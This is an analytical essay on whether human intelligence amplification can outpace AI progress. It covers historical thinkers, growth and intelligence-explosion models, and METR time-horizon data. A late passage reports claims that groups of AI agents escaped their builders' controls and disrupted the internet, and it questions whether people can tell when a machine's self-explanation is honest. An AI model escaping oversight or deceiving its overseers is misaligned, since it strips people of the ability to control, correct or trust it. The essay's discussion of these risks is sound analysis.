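# Whether human intelligence amplification can outpace machine progress and lead to superhuman intelligence

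## What the claim says and what it would require

Intelligence amplification (IA) means increasing what people can do intellectually. It is usually contrasted with artificial intelligence (AI), where a machine does the intellectual work on its own. Some forms of IA give people better outside tools, from the abacus to the search engine, without changing the brain. Others change the brain or the genome, for example by choosing among embryos or editing their DNA. Still others connect brains to computers through electrodes, or copy a particular brain into software and run the copy, which is called brain emulation.

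Superhuman intelligence is ability far above that of the best unaided humans in nearly all intellectual work. A machine could have it, as could a person with an edited genome or a person working through a machine. Several writers have held that it will arise only if people become more capable faster than machines do, or that it ought to arise that way. This view includes at least three separate claims, about who is able to design a superhuman mind, whether people with machines stay ahead of machines alone, and which route leads to superhuman intelligence first. Evidence that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others.

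### From Ashby to Vinge

The term "intelligence amplification" goes back to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) compared modern thinkers with Roman engineers, who could get more muscle power only by finding stronger slaves. The steam engine removed that limit. A workman whose muscles supply about a tenth of a horsepower now has a thousand at hand, and the same ratio applied to an ordinary mind would give an IQ of a million. Ashby took intelligence to be the power of appropriate selection, meaning the ability to pick the right answer out of many possible ones, and argued that selection can happen in two stages. For example, someone who picks one of two plumbers makes a one-bit choice, and a secretary then makes a 15.6-bit choice by finding that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory. In the same way, a designer's small selection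 of which machine to build can set off a much larger one. Ashby's amplifier, once built, runs without a person, so by today's usage it is closer to AI than to IA.

In 1957 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider logged his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. His paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while computers do the routine work in between. Licklider expected this partnership to be temporary and conceded the distant future to machines alone. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen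 to use it, though Licklider allowed that the fifteen might be "10 or 500". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in his notes *Licklider 1960* (2023), reads this as a forecast that the period of intelligence amplification may be a passing stage on the way to full automation.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who worked on computers as personal tools, attributed amplified intelligence to a system made up of a person, language, artifacts, methods and training. In his account, the system is more intelligent than the unaided person, but the person's native intelligence does not change. To show how much writing depends on the tool, his group tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Their writing was slower, larger and less precise, and Engelbart wondered what commerce, government and science would be like if nobody had a better writing tool.

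None of these three was writing about superhuman people. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made that connection in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which lists four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that wake up together with their users, computer interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different quality. He remarked that a thousand years of dog thoughts might never add up to one human insight.

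### The designer version

The most demanding form of the claim is that only amplified people could design a superhuman mind. Its clearest statement comes from Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University and founder of a genetic prediction company. In *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* (Nautilus, 2015), he described AI as a search through an effectively infinite space of possible programs, only a tiny part of which would behave intelligently. Evolution did a similar search by brute force over billions of years. People would have to rely on understanding, which Hsu thought was reaching its limits. Deep neural networks worked, but their builders could not explain why, and the field remained "largely an empirical black art". A researcher might get lucky and find a design beyond her understanding, but Hsu found it hard to imagine *systematic* improvement that way.

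Hsu also argued that genetic selection and editing would produce people well beyond any historical genius (he put the rough ceiling at an IQ of over 1,000), and that these people would design the machines of 2050 and after. He expected enhanced humans to drive change for a century and "perhaps eventually" fall behind.

The designer version of the claim needs two premises: that steady progress towards a superhuman mind requires designers who understand what they are building, and that this understanding is beyond people as they now are. The argument depends mostly on the first premise, and Ashby had already answered a similar claim, that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select. He described the homeostat, a device made of four interacting boxes that, when disturbed, tried one random internal setting after another until all four were stable again. Ashby had supplied about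 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed, and the machine found ones that did. Evolution, Hsu's own example, is a larger case, since it had no understanding at all and still produced human minds. This leaves a weaker version of the premise, that search without understanding is possible in principle but too inefficient to be how anyone builds a superhuman mind.

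The second premise depends on what "amplified" means. Every AI researcher already works with a computer, which is an outside tool of the kind Engelbart had in mind. If such tools count, the designer version is trivially true. It is a substantive claim only if "amplified" describes people whose own minds are better, which is how Hsu meant it.

Hsu had shifted his position by October 2023, when The Latecomer interviewed him for *The Future of Intelligence*. He agreed that AI progress may outstrip progress in genomics and thought it very plausible that artificial minds would take over scientific research. He still held that nobody really understands the processing inside a large neural net, but now allowed that such a net may work well anyway. He treated this as the ordinary case, whereas in 2015 he had described it as a researcher getting lucky.

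### The team version

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at Chapel Hill who built visualization tools for chemists, thought that AI had set itself the wrong goal. *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (Brooks, 1996), based on a 1994 lecture, summarizes his view as "IA > AI", where IA stands for intelligence amplification. He argued that "at any given level of available systems technology", a machine and a mind together can beat a machine that imitates a mind and works by itself, and he was ready to bet on this at chess. His evidence was AI's record up to then, especially that of expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. These became nearly impossible to maintain at around 2,500 to 3,000 rules, and their makers had begun to sell them as aids to people, such as a "pilot's assistant" or a "drilling advisor".

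Brooks's claim is strong because the words "at any given level" set no time limit on the partnership between human and machine, which Licklider expected to be temporary. They also mean that a fair test must give the team and the lone machine the same generation of technology.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which collected experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, distinguishes augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that a person with a machine does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than either one alone, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) uses the word in the same sense. If a doctor gets 70 cases in a hundred right, a program gets 80 and the two together get 75, there is augmentation without synergy, and the hospital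 would do better to let the program decide. Brooks's inequality requires synergy at every level of technology.

A team whose human member always accepts the machine's answers does only as well as the machine alone. The team does worse when the person overrules good answers, and better only when the person can tell which answers are bad or can supply something the machine lacks. The team version of the claim therefore requires that people keep an advantage in some part of the work and can judge where that part begins.

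In *The AI Singularity is Dead; Long Live the Cybernetic Singularity*, the science blogger Kyle Munkittrick (2011) compared people and computers to two halves of a brain, in which people abstract, invent and imagine while computers calculate, analyse and retrieve. He knew of no program that could do the first kind of thinking, so he expected progress to come from better and closer links between the two, until nobody could say where the person stopped and the machine began. He expected no sudden takeoff, because interfaces improve gradually and a human being would be at the centre of each combined mind. On this view, the superhuman intelligence is the person and machine together. The argument depends on the division of labour lasting, because if machines learn to invent, a human partner would no longer be necessary, however close the link.

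### The race version

Vinge claimed that IA is probably a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Building up from a working mind ought to be easier than first finding out what a mind is and then making one. He did not think amplification was necessary, since any of the four roads might lead to superhuman intelligence, and he took seriously I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. One of his modest examples of existing amplification was that a Ph.D. with a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

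This leads to the race version of the claim, that superhuman minds will be human in origin only if amplification produces them before AI does. Taken alone, this is close to a truism. It becomes substantive when combined with the forecast, and the hope, that IA will be faster. Vinge was divided about the hope. The best outcome he could picture was humans becoming their own successors. Yet he had looked to IA for a safer path and came away unsure, since amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with an evolved taste for deadly competition, and a mind made from scratch might turn out kinder. In his later notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2010), he thought that people and their near-term enhancements could keep up with early events and perhaps influence them, but that biological life "doesn't have legs" over the longer run.

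The race version and the designer version differ most in what they rule out. If a laboratory staffed by ordinary people built a superhuman machine, the designer version would be false, because it sets a condition on every kind of superhuman intelligence. The race version would not be refuted, because it sets a condition only on superhuman intelligence that comes from humans, and the machine would have arrived with that condition unmet. Superhuman people could still follow, since the machine might make them possible, so the race version is best read as a claim about the *first* superhuman minds.

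### What "outpace" can mean

To say that people outpace machines may mean that they are at a higher level, that they are improving faster, or that they will reach some milestone earlier. These can differ, since people could be ahead while machines are catching up. The team version requires a person and a machine together to be at a higher level than the machine alone at every moment. The race version requires people to reach a milestone before machines do. The designer version has a different milestone, because it requires people to become able to understand superhuman minds before anyone can build one. In all three versions, growth rates matter only because they affect who is at a higher level and who reaches the milestone first.

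That effect is simple to work out if one pretends for a moment that ability is a single number. Let people start k times as capable as machines, let machine ability double every Tm years and let human ability double every Th years. After t years machines have grown by a factor of 2^(t/Tm) and people by a factor of 2^(t/Th). The machines draw level when the first factor is k times the second, which gives

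t = log₂(k) / (1/Tm − 1/Th)

With a head start of 1,000, machines doubling yearly and people doubling every ten years, log₂(k) is about 10, the denominator is 0.9, and the crossing comes after about 11 years. If people did not improve at all it would come after 10. A doubling of human ability each decade, which would be without precedent, buys a single year. Other values for the human doubling time, with machines still doubling yearly, give these crossing times:

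| Human doubling time | Head start of 1,000 | Head start of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |
| 10 years | 11.1 years | 22.1 years |
| 5 years | 12.5 years | 24.9 years |
| 2 years | 19.9 years | 39.9 years |
| 1.25 years | 49.8 years | 99.7 years |
| 1 year | never | never |

A head start a thousand times larger only doubles the time machines take to catch up. That time depends little on the rate of human improvement until this rate comes close to the machine rate, and then depends on it almost entirely.

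The side that improves more slowly can still reach a fixed threshold first. In the first example, if superhuman intelligence begins at twice the present human level, people reach it in year 10 and machines just before year 11, although machines improve ten times as fast. If it begins at four times the present level, people need 20 years and machines need 12. With these numbers, amplification wins only if the threshold is below about 2.15 times present human ability, the level people will have reached when machines catch up.

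Present-day advocates of amplification mostly have to argue about timing. In *FAQ: Isn’t AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen reports the standard objection that artificial general intelligence will probably come within a decade or two, too soon for reprogenetics, the genomic engineering of the human germline, to matter. He answers that nobody should be so confident of the date, and that work on amplification has a large positive effect even if the date is probably right.

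None of these figures is a forecast, because nobody has a scale on which to measure k. IQ doesn't work because test-makers set it by ranking people against other people. A score of 200 is therefore not twice a score of 100, and Ashby's IQ of a million has no meaning as a test result. Even with a different test, k would vary from task to task, because people and computers work so differently. Licklider described people as noisy and slow but able to reprogram themselves as they go, and computers as fast, exact and single-minded. Machines passed people at arithmetic long ago. With the doubling times of the first example, machines would catch up in under four years on a task where people lead by a factor of 10, and in 22 years on one where people lead by a factor of a million. Choosing a single date between those two requires deciding how much each task counts.

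A machine that beat the best people at nearly every intellectual task would be superhuman under any reasonable weighting of abilities. The writer Kevin Kelly therefore goes too far when he concludes, on his site The Technium, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. His point does hold for the years before such a machine exists, when machines lead on some tasks and people on others, and "ahead" has no settled meaning. The steady doubling is another weakness. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, says two common mistakes are extrapolating a trend with no clear finish line and assuming that its inputs will keep growing at the same rate.

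### Better AI is also a better tool

The formula also treats the two doubling times as independent, which is a more serious problem for the argument over IA. A person who works with AI gets a better tool whenever the AI improves, so part of each machine gain also increases what the person can do. Vinge noted in 1993 that advances in AI would often have applications in IA "and vice versa".

Suppose that brains stay as they are and people improve only through the machines they use, with a share c of each machine doubling passing through to them. Their doubling time is then Tm/c. If machines double every year and a tenth of each doubling reaches people, people double every ten years, as in the first example. If half reached them, they would double every two years and keep their lead for about 20 years. If all of it did, they would keep their lead forever, which is the purest form of the team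 version. For any share below one, the crossing time is Tm × log₂(k) / (1 − c). Doubling the speed of AI progress therefore makes people improve twice as fast but still halves the time until machines catch up with them.

Biological amplification depends less on AI but still uses it. Hsu predicts traits from DNA with machine learning, and in 2015 he hoped that better minds would invent better learning methods, which would in turn help produce better minds. Those methods would also improve AI. In the first example, amplification delayed the crossing by about a year. If the amplified people worked on AI and sped up its progress by a tenth, they would erase that delay. Whether amplification helps people stay ahead therefore depends partly on what the amplified people choose to do.

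The share c may shrink as machines improve. Licklider noticed in 1960 that in some large computer systems the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", doing the jobs that engineers had not managed to automate. An improvement to a system of that kind takes another job away from the operator without adding to what the operator can do.

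## A takeoff that needs no amplified humans

The main rival to the amplification view is a machine-only takeoff, in which AI reaches superhuman intelligence by improving AI. The formula for when machines catch up with people assumed that the machines' doubling time was fixed. In a machine-only takeoff, that time can shrink without any contribution from more capable people.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

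I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could design one better still. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

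Good's premise is stronger than his argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same chain. But his conclusion does not follow from the premise alone. If the second machine is 50% better than the first, the third 25% better than the second, the fourth 12.5% better than the third and so on, every machine designs a better one, but none is ever 2.5 times as good as the first. An explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly and that each does not take too long.

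The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this into an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. At first, people supply all of the effort. A more capable system contributes some of its own, and past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, it contributes more than everyone outside it. From then on, a gain in the system's intelligence also increases optimization power. Growth is then roughly exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than exponential if it falls.

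The equation applies to brains as well as to machines, and Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be higher on the biological routes. Better nutrition brings large gains where people are malnourished and almost none elsewhere. Drugs might improve concentration or memory, but further gains would then be hard to find. He expected genetic enhancement to get easier and then harder again. Selective breeding takes many generations, while choosing among embryos would give access to useful variants that people already carry. Once parents could combine the best of these, further progress would require inventing new ones. Even while progress was easy, each enhanced generation would have to grow up before it could contribute, whereas a copy of a trained program can start work at once. Bostrom thought this delay was a strong reason to doubt a fast takeoff by this route.

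Bostrom also suggested that a machine reaching human level might make large gains from unused resources, such as cheap hardware to run on or libraries of text that it could process in days. Critics of the book answered that builders would have used both before machines reached that level. The history of language models supports the critics, since these systems were trained on much of the internet's text long before they could do a day's work. A fast machine takeoff therefore has to come mainly from growing optimization power, and the equation alone doesn't specify how fast that power grows or how quickly recalcitrance rises against it.

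### The software loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, replace both terms with quantities that can be measured, at least roughly. They hold the stock of computer chips fixed, so chip factories neither limit nor drive progress, and count everything else as software: the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the tools around the finished model. They then ask what happens once AI can do every task a remote worker at an AI company does. If progress keeps accelerating under these conditions, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

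Even with fixed hardware, the AI workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the computers needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do the whole job might be slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, and the workforce would become very large only as efficiency improved.

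Their toy model shows how such a workforce can either speed up or stall. It starts with one AI researcher who writes a paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and the number keeps rising by half each time, the second doubling lasts a month and a half and each later one is shorter still. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows if it needs more.

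The general version needs only one parameter. Let S be the quality of AI software and C the cumulative research effort that has gone into it, both measured relative to some starting date. Then

S = C^r

where r, the returns parameter, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. An improvement in capability counts as one doubling of S if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.

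To double S, researchers have to multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore starts from a C that is 2^(1/r) times as large as at the start of the doubling before, and takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort. But AI is now doing the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month on the same hardware. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives

length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

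With r = 1.2 the exponent is 0.83 − 1 = −0.17 and the ratio is about 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. With r = 0.7 the exponent is 1.43 − 1 = 0.43 and the ratio is about 1.35, so each takes 35% longer. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings, which make the software about 1,000 times better, take these times:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
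|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

At r = 1.2, even infinitely many doublings take only about nine months in total, so under the formula software quality becomes infinite by then. No real system will do that, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches the physical limits of its hardware, though they see no good reason for those limits to lie just above human level. An r below 1 can still bring substantial change. At r = 0.7, the first five doublings, a 32-fold gain, happen within 300 days. Eth and Davidson put that in the same range as a year of total AI progress at the time they wrote.

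The model is a special case of Bostrom's equation. Optimization power is proportional to S, and recalcitrance is proportional to S^(1/r − 1). Recalcitrance is therefore constant when r is 1, rises with software quality when r is below 1, and falls when r is above 1. It can fall even though researchers normally find the easy ideas first. Each doubling of software quality takes more effort than the one before it, whatever the value of r, but a fixed absolute step can take less effort because it becomes a smaller fraction of what the software can already do.

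### Estimates of r

The same formula holds before automation, when people do the research, so we can estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from the research group Epoch. For image recognition, the field they thought most relevant, the central value was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The others were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that trial-and-error learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard type. Most of these figures exclude improvements that let a system do new things and improvements made after the main training run. Eth and Davidson raised their guess to between 1 and 4 to allow for both, then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to hold hardware constant. They put the chance of a software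 intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews the same estimates and finds them inconclusive, but strong enough that people should prepare for explosive growth. Even for chess, which has the best data, the estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, just over one standard error below the critical value of 1.

Newer data put r almost exactly at the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the computation needed to *run* a model at a fixed level of performance, because that determines how many AI researchers fit on the same chips. In its baseline, efficiency grows by 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5 times) and research inputs by 0.86 (about 2.4 times). Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.07 for efficiency alone, at which each doubling would take 96% as long as the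 last. The 0.92 pools four estimates. The most direct estimate tracks the fall in computation needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. It is 1.17, which would give an r of 1.36, but it comes from a few openly available models over a short period.

More data of this sort may not settle the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that software and computing power grew together throughout the period behind these estimates, so some of the apparent return on research may have come from bigger computers. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when trained with a great deal of computation, so it would have looked like a minor invention if hardware had not improved. The paper also notes that economists have checked growth models of this type against growth of a few per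 cent a year, which is far slower than doubling every month.

### Would research run out of computers?

That confounding leads to what Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes as one of the strongest objections to the model. AI research consists largely of experiments, which need computers. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

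How much this matters depends on how well labour can substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats research effort as a function of research compute, K, and cognitive labour, L, with an elasticity of substitution σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, each is of little use without the other. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, for example, effort is 2 / (1/K + 1/L). If K stays at 1, increasing L from 1 towards infinity raises effort from 1 to at most 2, which doubles the pace of research.

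In the middle case, σ = 1, there is no such ceiling, but extra labour adds less than the simple model assumed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds. Doubling the labour then multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26, instead of 2. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if r is above 3. Among the fields Epoch measured, only the logic-puzzle solvers would qualify. The post concludes that allowing for compute cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. It proposes tests, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

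Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If algorithms improve until a laptop can train a system the size of GPT-3 (an OpenAI model from 2020), everyone with a laptop can run experiments of that size, and a fixed stock of chips supports more and more of them. Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Plentiful labour also makes it possible to find bugs before a run starts and stop a failing run early. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that useful experiments may have to grow along with the frontier, which would weaken this reply. If researchers can no longer learn anything about the best systems from a GPT-3-sized run, being able to do one on a laptop is of little use.

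Some direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published in November 2026 after getting unusual access to the company. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) infers from it that extra AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress there, although computing power had not grown any faster. In the example with a ceiling of 2, that would have required an infinite workforce, so Davidson concludes that the strictest bottleneck views are wrong. A milder view remains possible because the ceiling depends on the starting point. If labour has been the scarcer input until now, the first doubling of pace is easy and compute becomes the constraint later. He thinks this was always the most plausible form of the objection and that the explosion "could go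 either way". Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how firm the doubling estimate is.

Training time is a separate constraint. Leading models train for months, and progress that has to wait for each run cannot double every week. But the runs can get shorter. If the first takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of them fit into 20 months. Eth and Davidson expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it, though developers would have to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, which leaves less for improving the next system.

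### What happens to human ability in the model

In the model, human ability matters only as the source of research effort before automation. Suppose monthly effort is H + A, where H comes from people and A from machines. When H and A are equal, doubling every human researcher's ability adds as much effort as one doubling of software. Ten software doublings later, A is about 1,000 times H, and doubling human ability adds only about 0.1% to the total. Eth and Davidson describe people at this stage as "completely cut out of the cycle". Greater human ability also cannot change r, because r describes how software responds to effort, whoever supplies it.

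Amplification matters much more while some research tasks still need a person. If AI does 95% of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before. People who worked twice as fast would raise that limit to 40. The value of a more able researcher therefore rises as automation proceeds, then drops to almost nothing once machines can do every task. To affect the takeoff, amplification would have to arrive before then, unless there is some necessary task that machines still can't do.

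Laws and public opinion could still affect the outcome. Eth and Davidson imagine the public slowing AI progress when it feels too fast and letting it speed up when it feels slow. Governments tightened and loosened covid restrictions in a similar way, which kept each infected person passing the virus to about one other. This might hold AI to steady exponential growth, but it requires political agreement, which high intelligence does not guarantee.

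### The measured machine rate

While r remains uncertain, the current pace of machine improvement can be measured directly. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold every year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

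According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and the model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Results vary widely even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

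Because the unit is human time, the measure allows a rough comparison of amplification with machine progress. If every expert whom METR timed worked twice as fast, every task would be half as long and every model's horizon would halve. At the present rate, the models would make up the difference in 3.6 months. If the experts worked ten times as fast, the models would need a year. Amplified people might also solve problems that no expert can solve today in any amount of time, and the measure would not include that benefit at all.

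A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often misread it as the length of time the AI can work unattended. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. A horizon of 27 hours also does not mean that a company can hand over all its three-day jobs. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the professionals METR timed are closer to new hires than to people who already know the project. Success half the time is also not good enough for much real work. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, and a horizon of about two minutes for one model making coffee in a real kitchen.

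The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. In the January note, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR (2026) found in March that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times included. A systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The doubling time would also be off if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but this bias remains untested.

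The main dispute is whether the trend extends to messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models on millions of attempts. METR's update included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the newest models had improved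 at designing evaluations, moving in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it.

This gap matters for the takeoff model because choosing what to investigate next is part of AI research and is hard to score. As long as people are better at it, they will still do some of that last 5% of tasks. But a constant gap of a factor of 40 would delay machines by only about 19 months, at a doubling every 3.6 months. For people to keep their advantage, the gap has to keep widening. Naam reports that it did from June to October 2026, but METR's researchers say they cannot yet establish whether it is widening.

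### The designer version against the record

The designer version holds that only amplified people could design a superhuman mind. It rested on Hsu's doubt that anyone could improve AI systematically without understanding it. But AI has improved very systematically, with the length of tasks it can complete doubling repeatedly since 2019, when METR's series of models begins.

The builders' understanding did not keep pace. In training, a computer adjusts the billions of numbers inside a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. People choose the procedure and the data, but not the numbers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton was responding to Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had argued that networks may be easier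 to understand than researchers believed. Cammarata's example was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. It had looked hopelessly tangled, but he now thinks it detects a V shape common to the two. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Even if Cammarata is right, the understanding came years after people built the network.

Systems made in this way have since done things that neither their makers nor anyone else could do. Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released with a computer-checkable version. The conjecture concerns how closely any fast program can approximate the best answer to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction.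 In December 2026, GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of space. The people who built these systems had ordinary brains. They were helped only by outside tools such as computers and, lately, AI, which do not count as amplification in Hsu's sense.

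This refutes the premise that steady progress requires designers who understand what they are building. It also weakens the fallback claim that search without understanding is possible in principle but hopelessly inefficient. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, and that developers trained the most powerful systems of early 2025 with close to 10^26. Using about 100 times as many operations is wasteful, and the comparison leaves out whatever evolution had already put into the brain. But companies can afford it, and they did not need the billions of years that evolution took.

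The record doesn't refute the conclusion outright, because no system has yet shown ability far above the best people in nearly all intellectual work, and the results on judgement suggest that public models are still some way from it. A defender of the designer version can still argue that blind search will stop short of that level. But the defender now has to explain why a method that produced a new construction in complexity theory should fail at choosing research directions. Our lack of understanding of the networks can't be the explanation, because it didn't prevent the earlier successes.

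None of this refutes the narrower claim that people need to understand a superhuman mind to make a *safe* one. People can check a proof line by line without knowing anything about the system that wrote it, but they cannot check the system's aims, or its behavior in untested situations, in that way. Newsroom America also mentions reports over the summer that large groups of AI agents had escaped the controls of the leading companies that built them and disrupted the public internet, in many cases without those companies knowing. Those companies knew how to build the agents well before they knew how to supervise them. AI might supply the missing understanding, and Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it amounts to hoping that it will. But people who cannot understand the machine's workings themselves have limited ways to tell whether its explanation is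 honest.

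## Chess teams of humans and computers

The claim that humans working with computers can stay ahead of computers alone has been tested for longer in chess than in any other kind of intellectual work, and the result of a game shows clearly who did better. The test is also demanding, because programs could already beat almost everyone by the early 1990s.

### Brooks's bet and the freestyle tournaments

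Brooks said that if a computer ever beat the world chess champion, he wanted to see the champion play it again with a good chess tool, and he would bet on the champion. Vinge had already called in 1993 for chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers. Letting programs compete had helped AI research, and he expected letting teams compete to do the same for intelligence amplification.

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. IBM then retired the machine, so Brooks's match never took place. In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program during the game. Because both players have this help, their games cannot show whether a human with a program would beat a program playing alone.

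Freestyle chess came closer to Brooks's match because it allowed any mixture of people and machines. Eight large freestyle tournaments took place online between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could be people, programs, or "centaurs", people who analyse the game with a program and make the final decision themselves. Programs were by then stronger than the best human players, but *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a centaur team consistently finished first, as Brooks would have expected.

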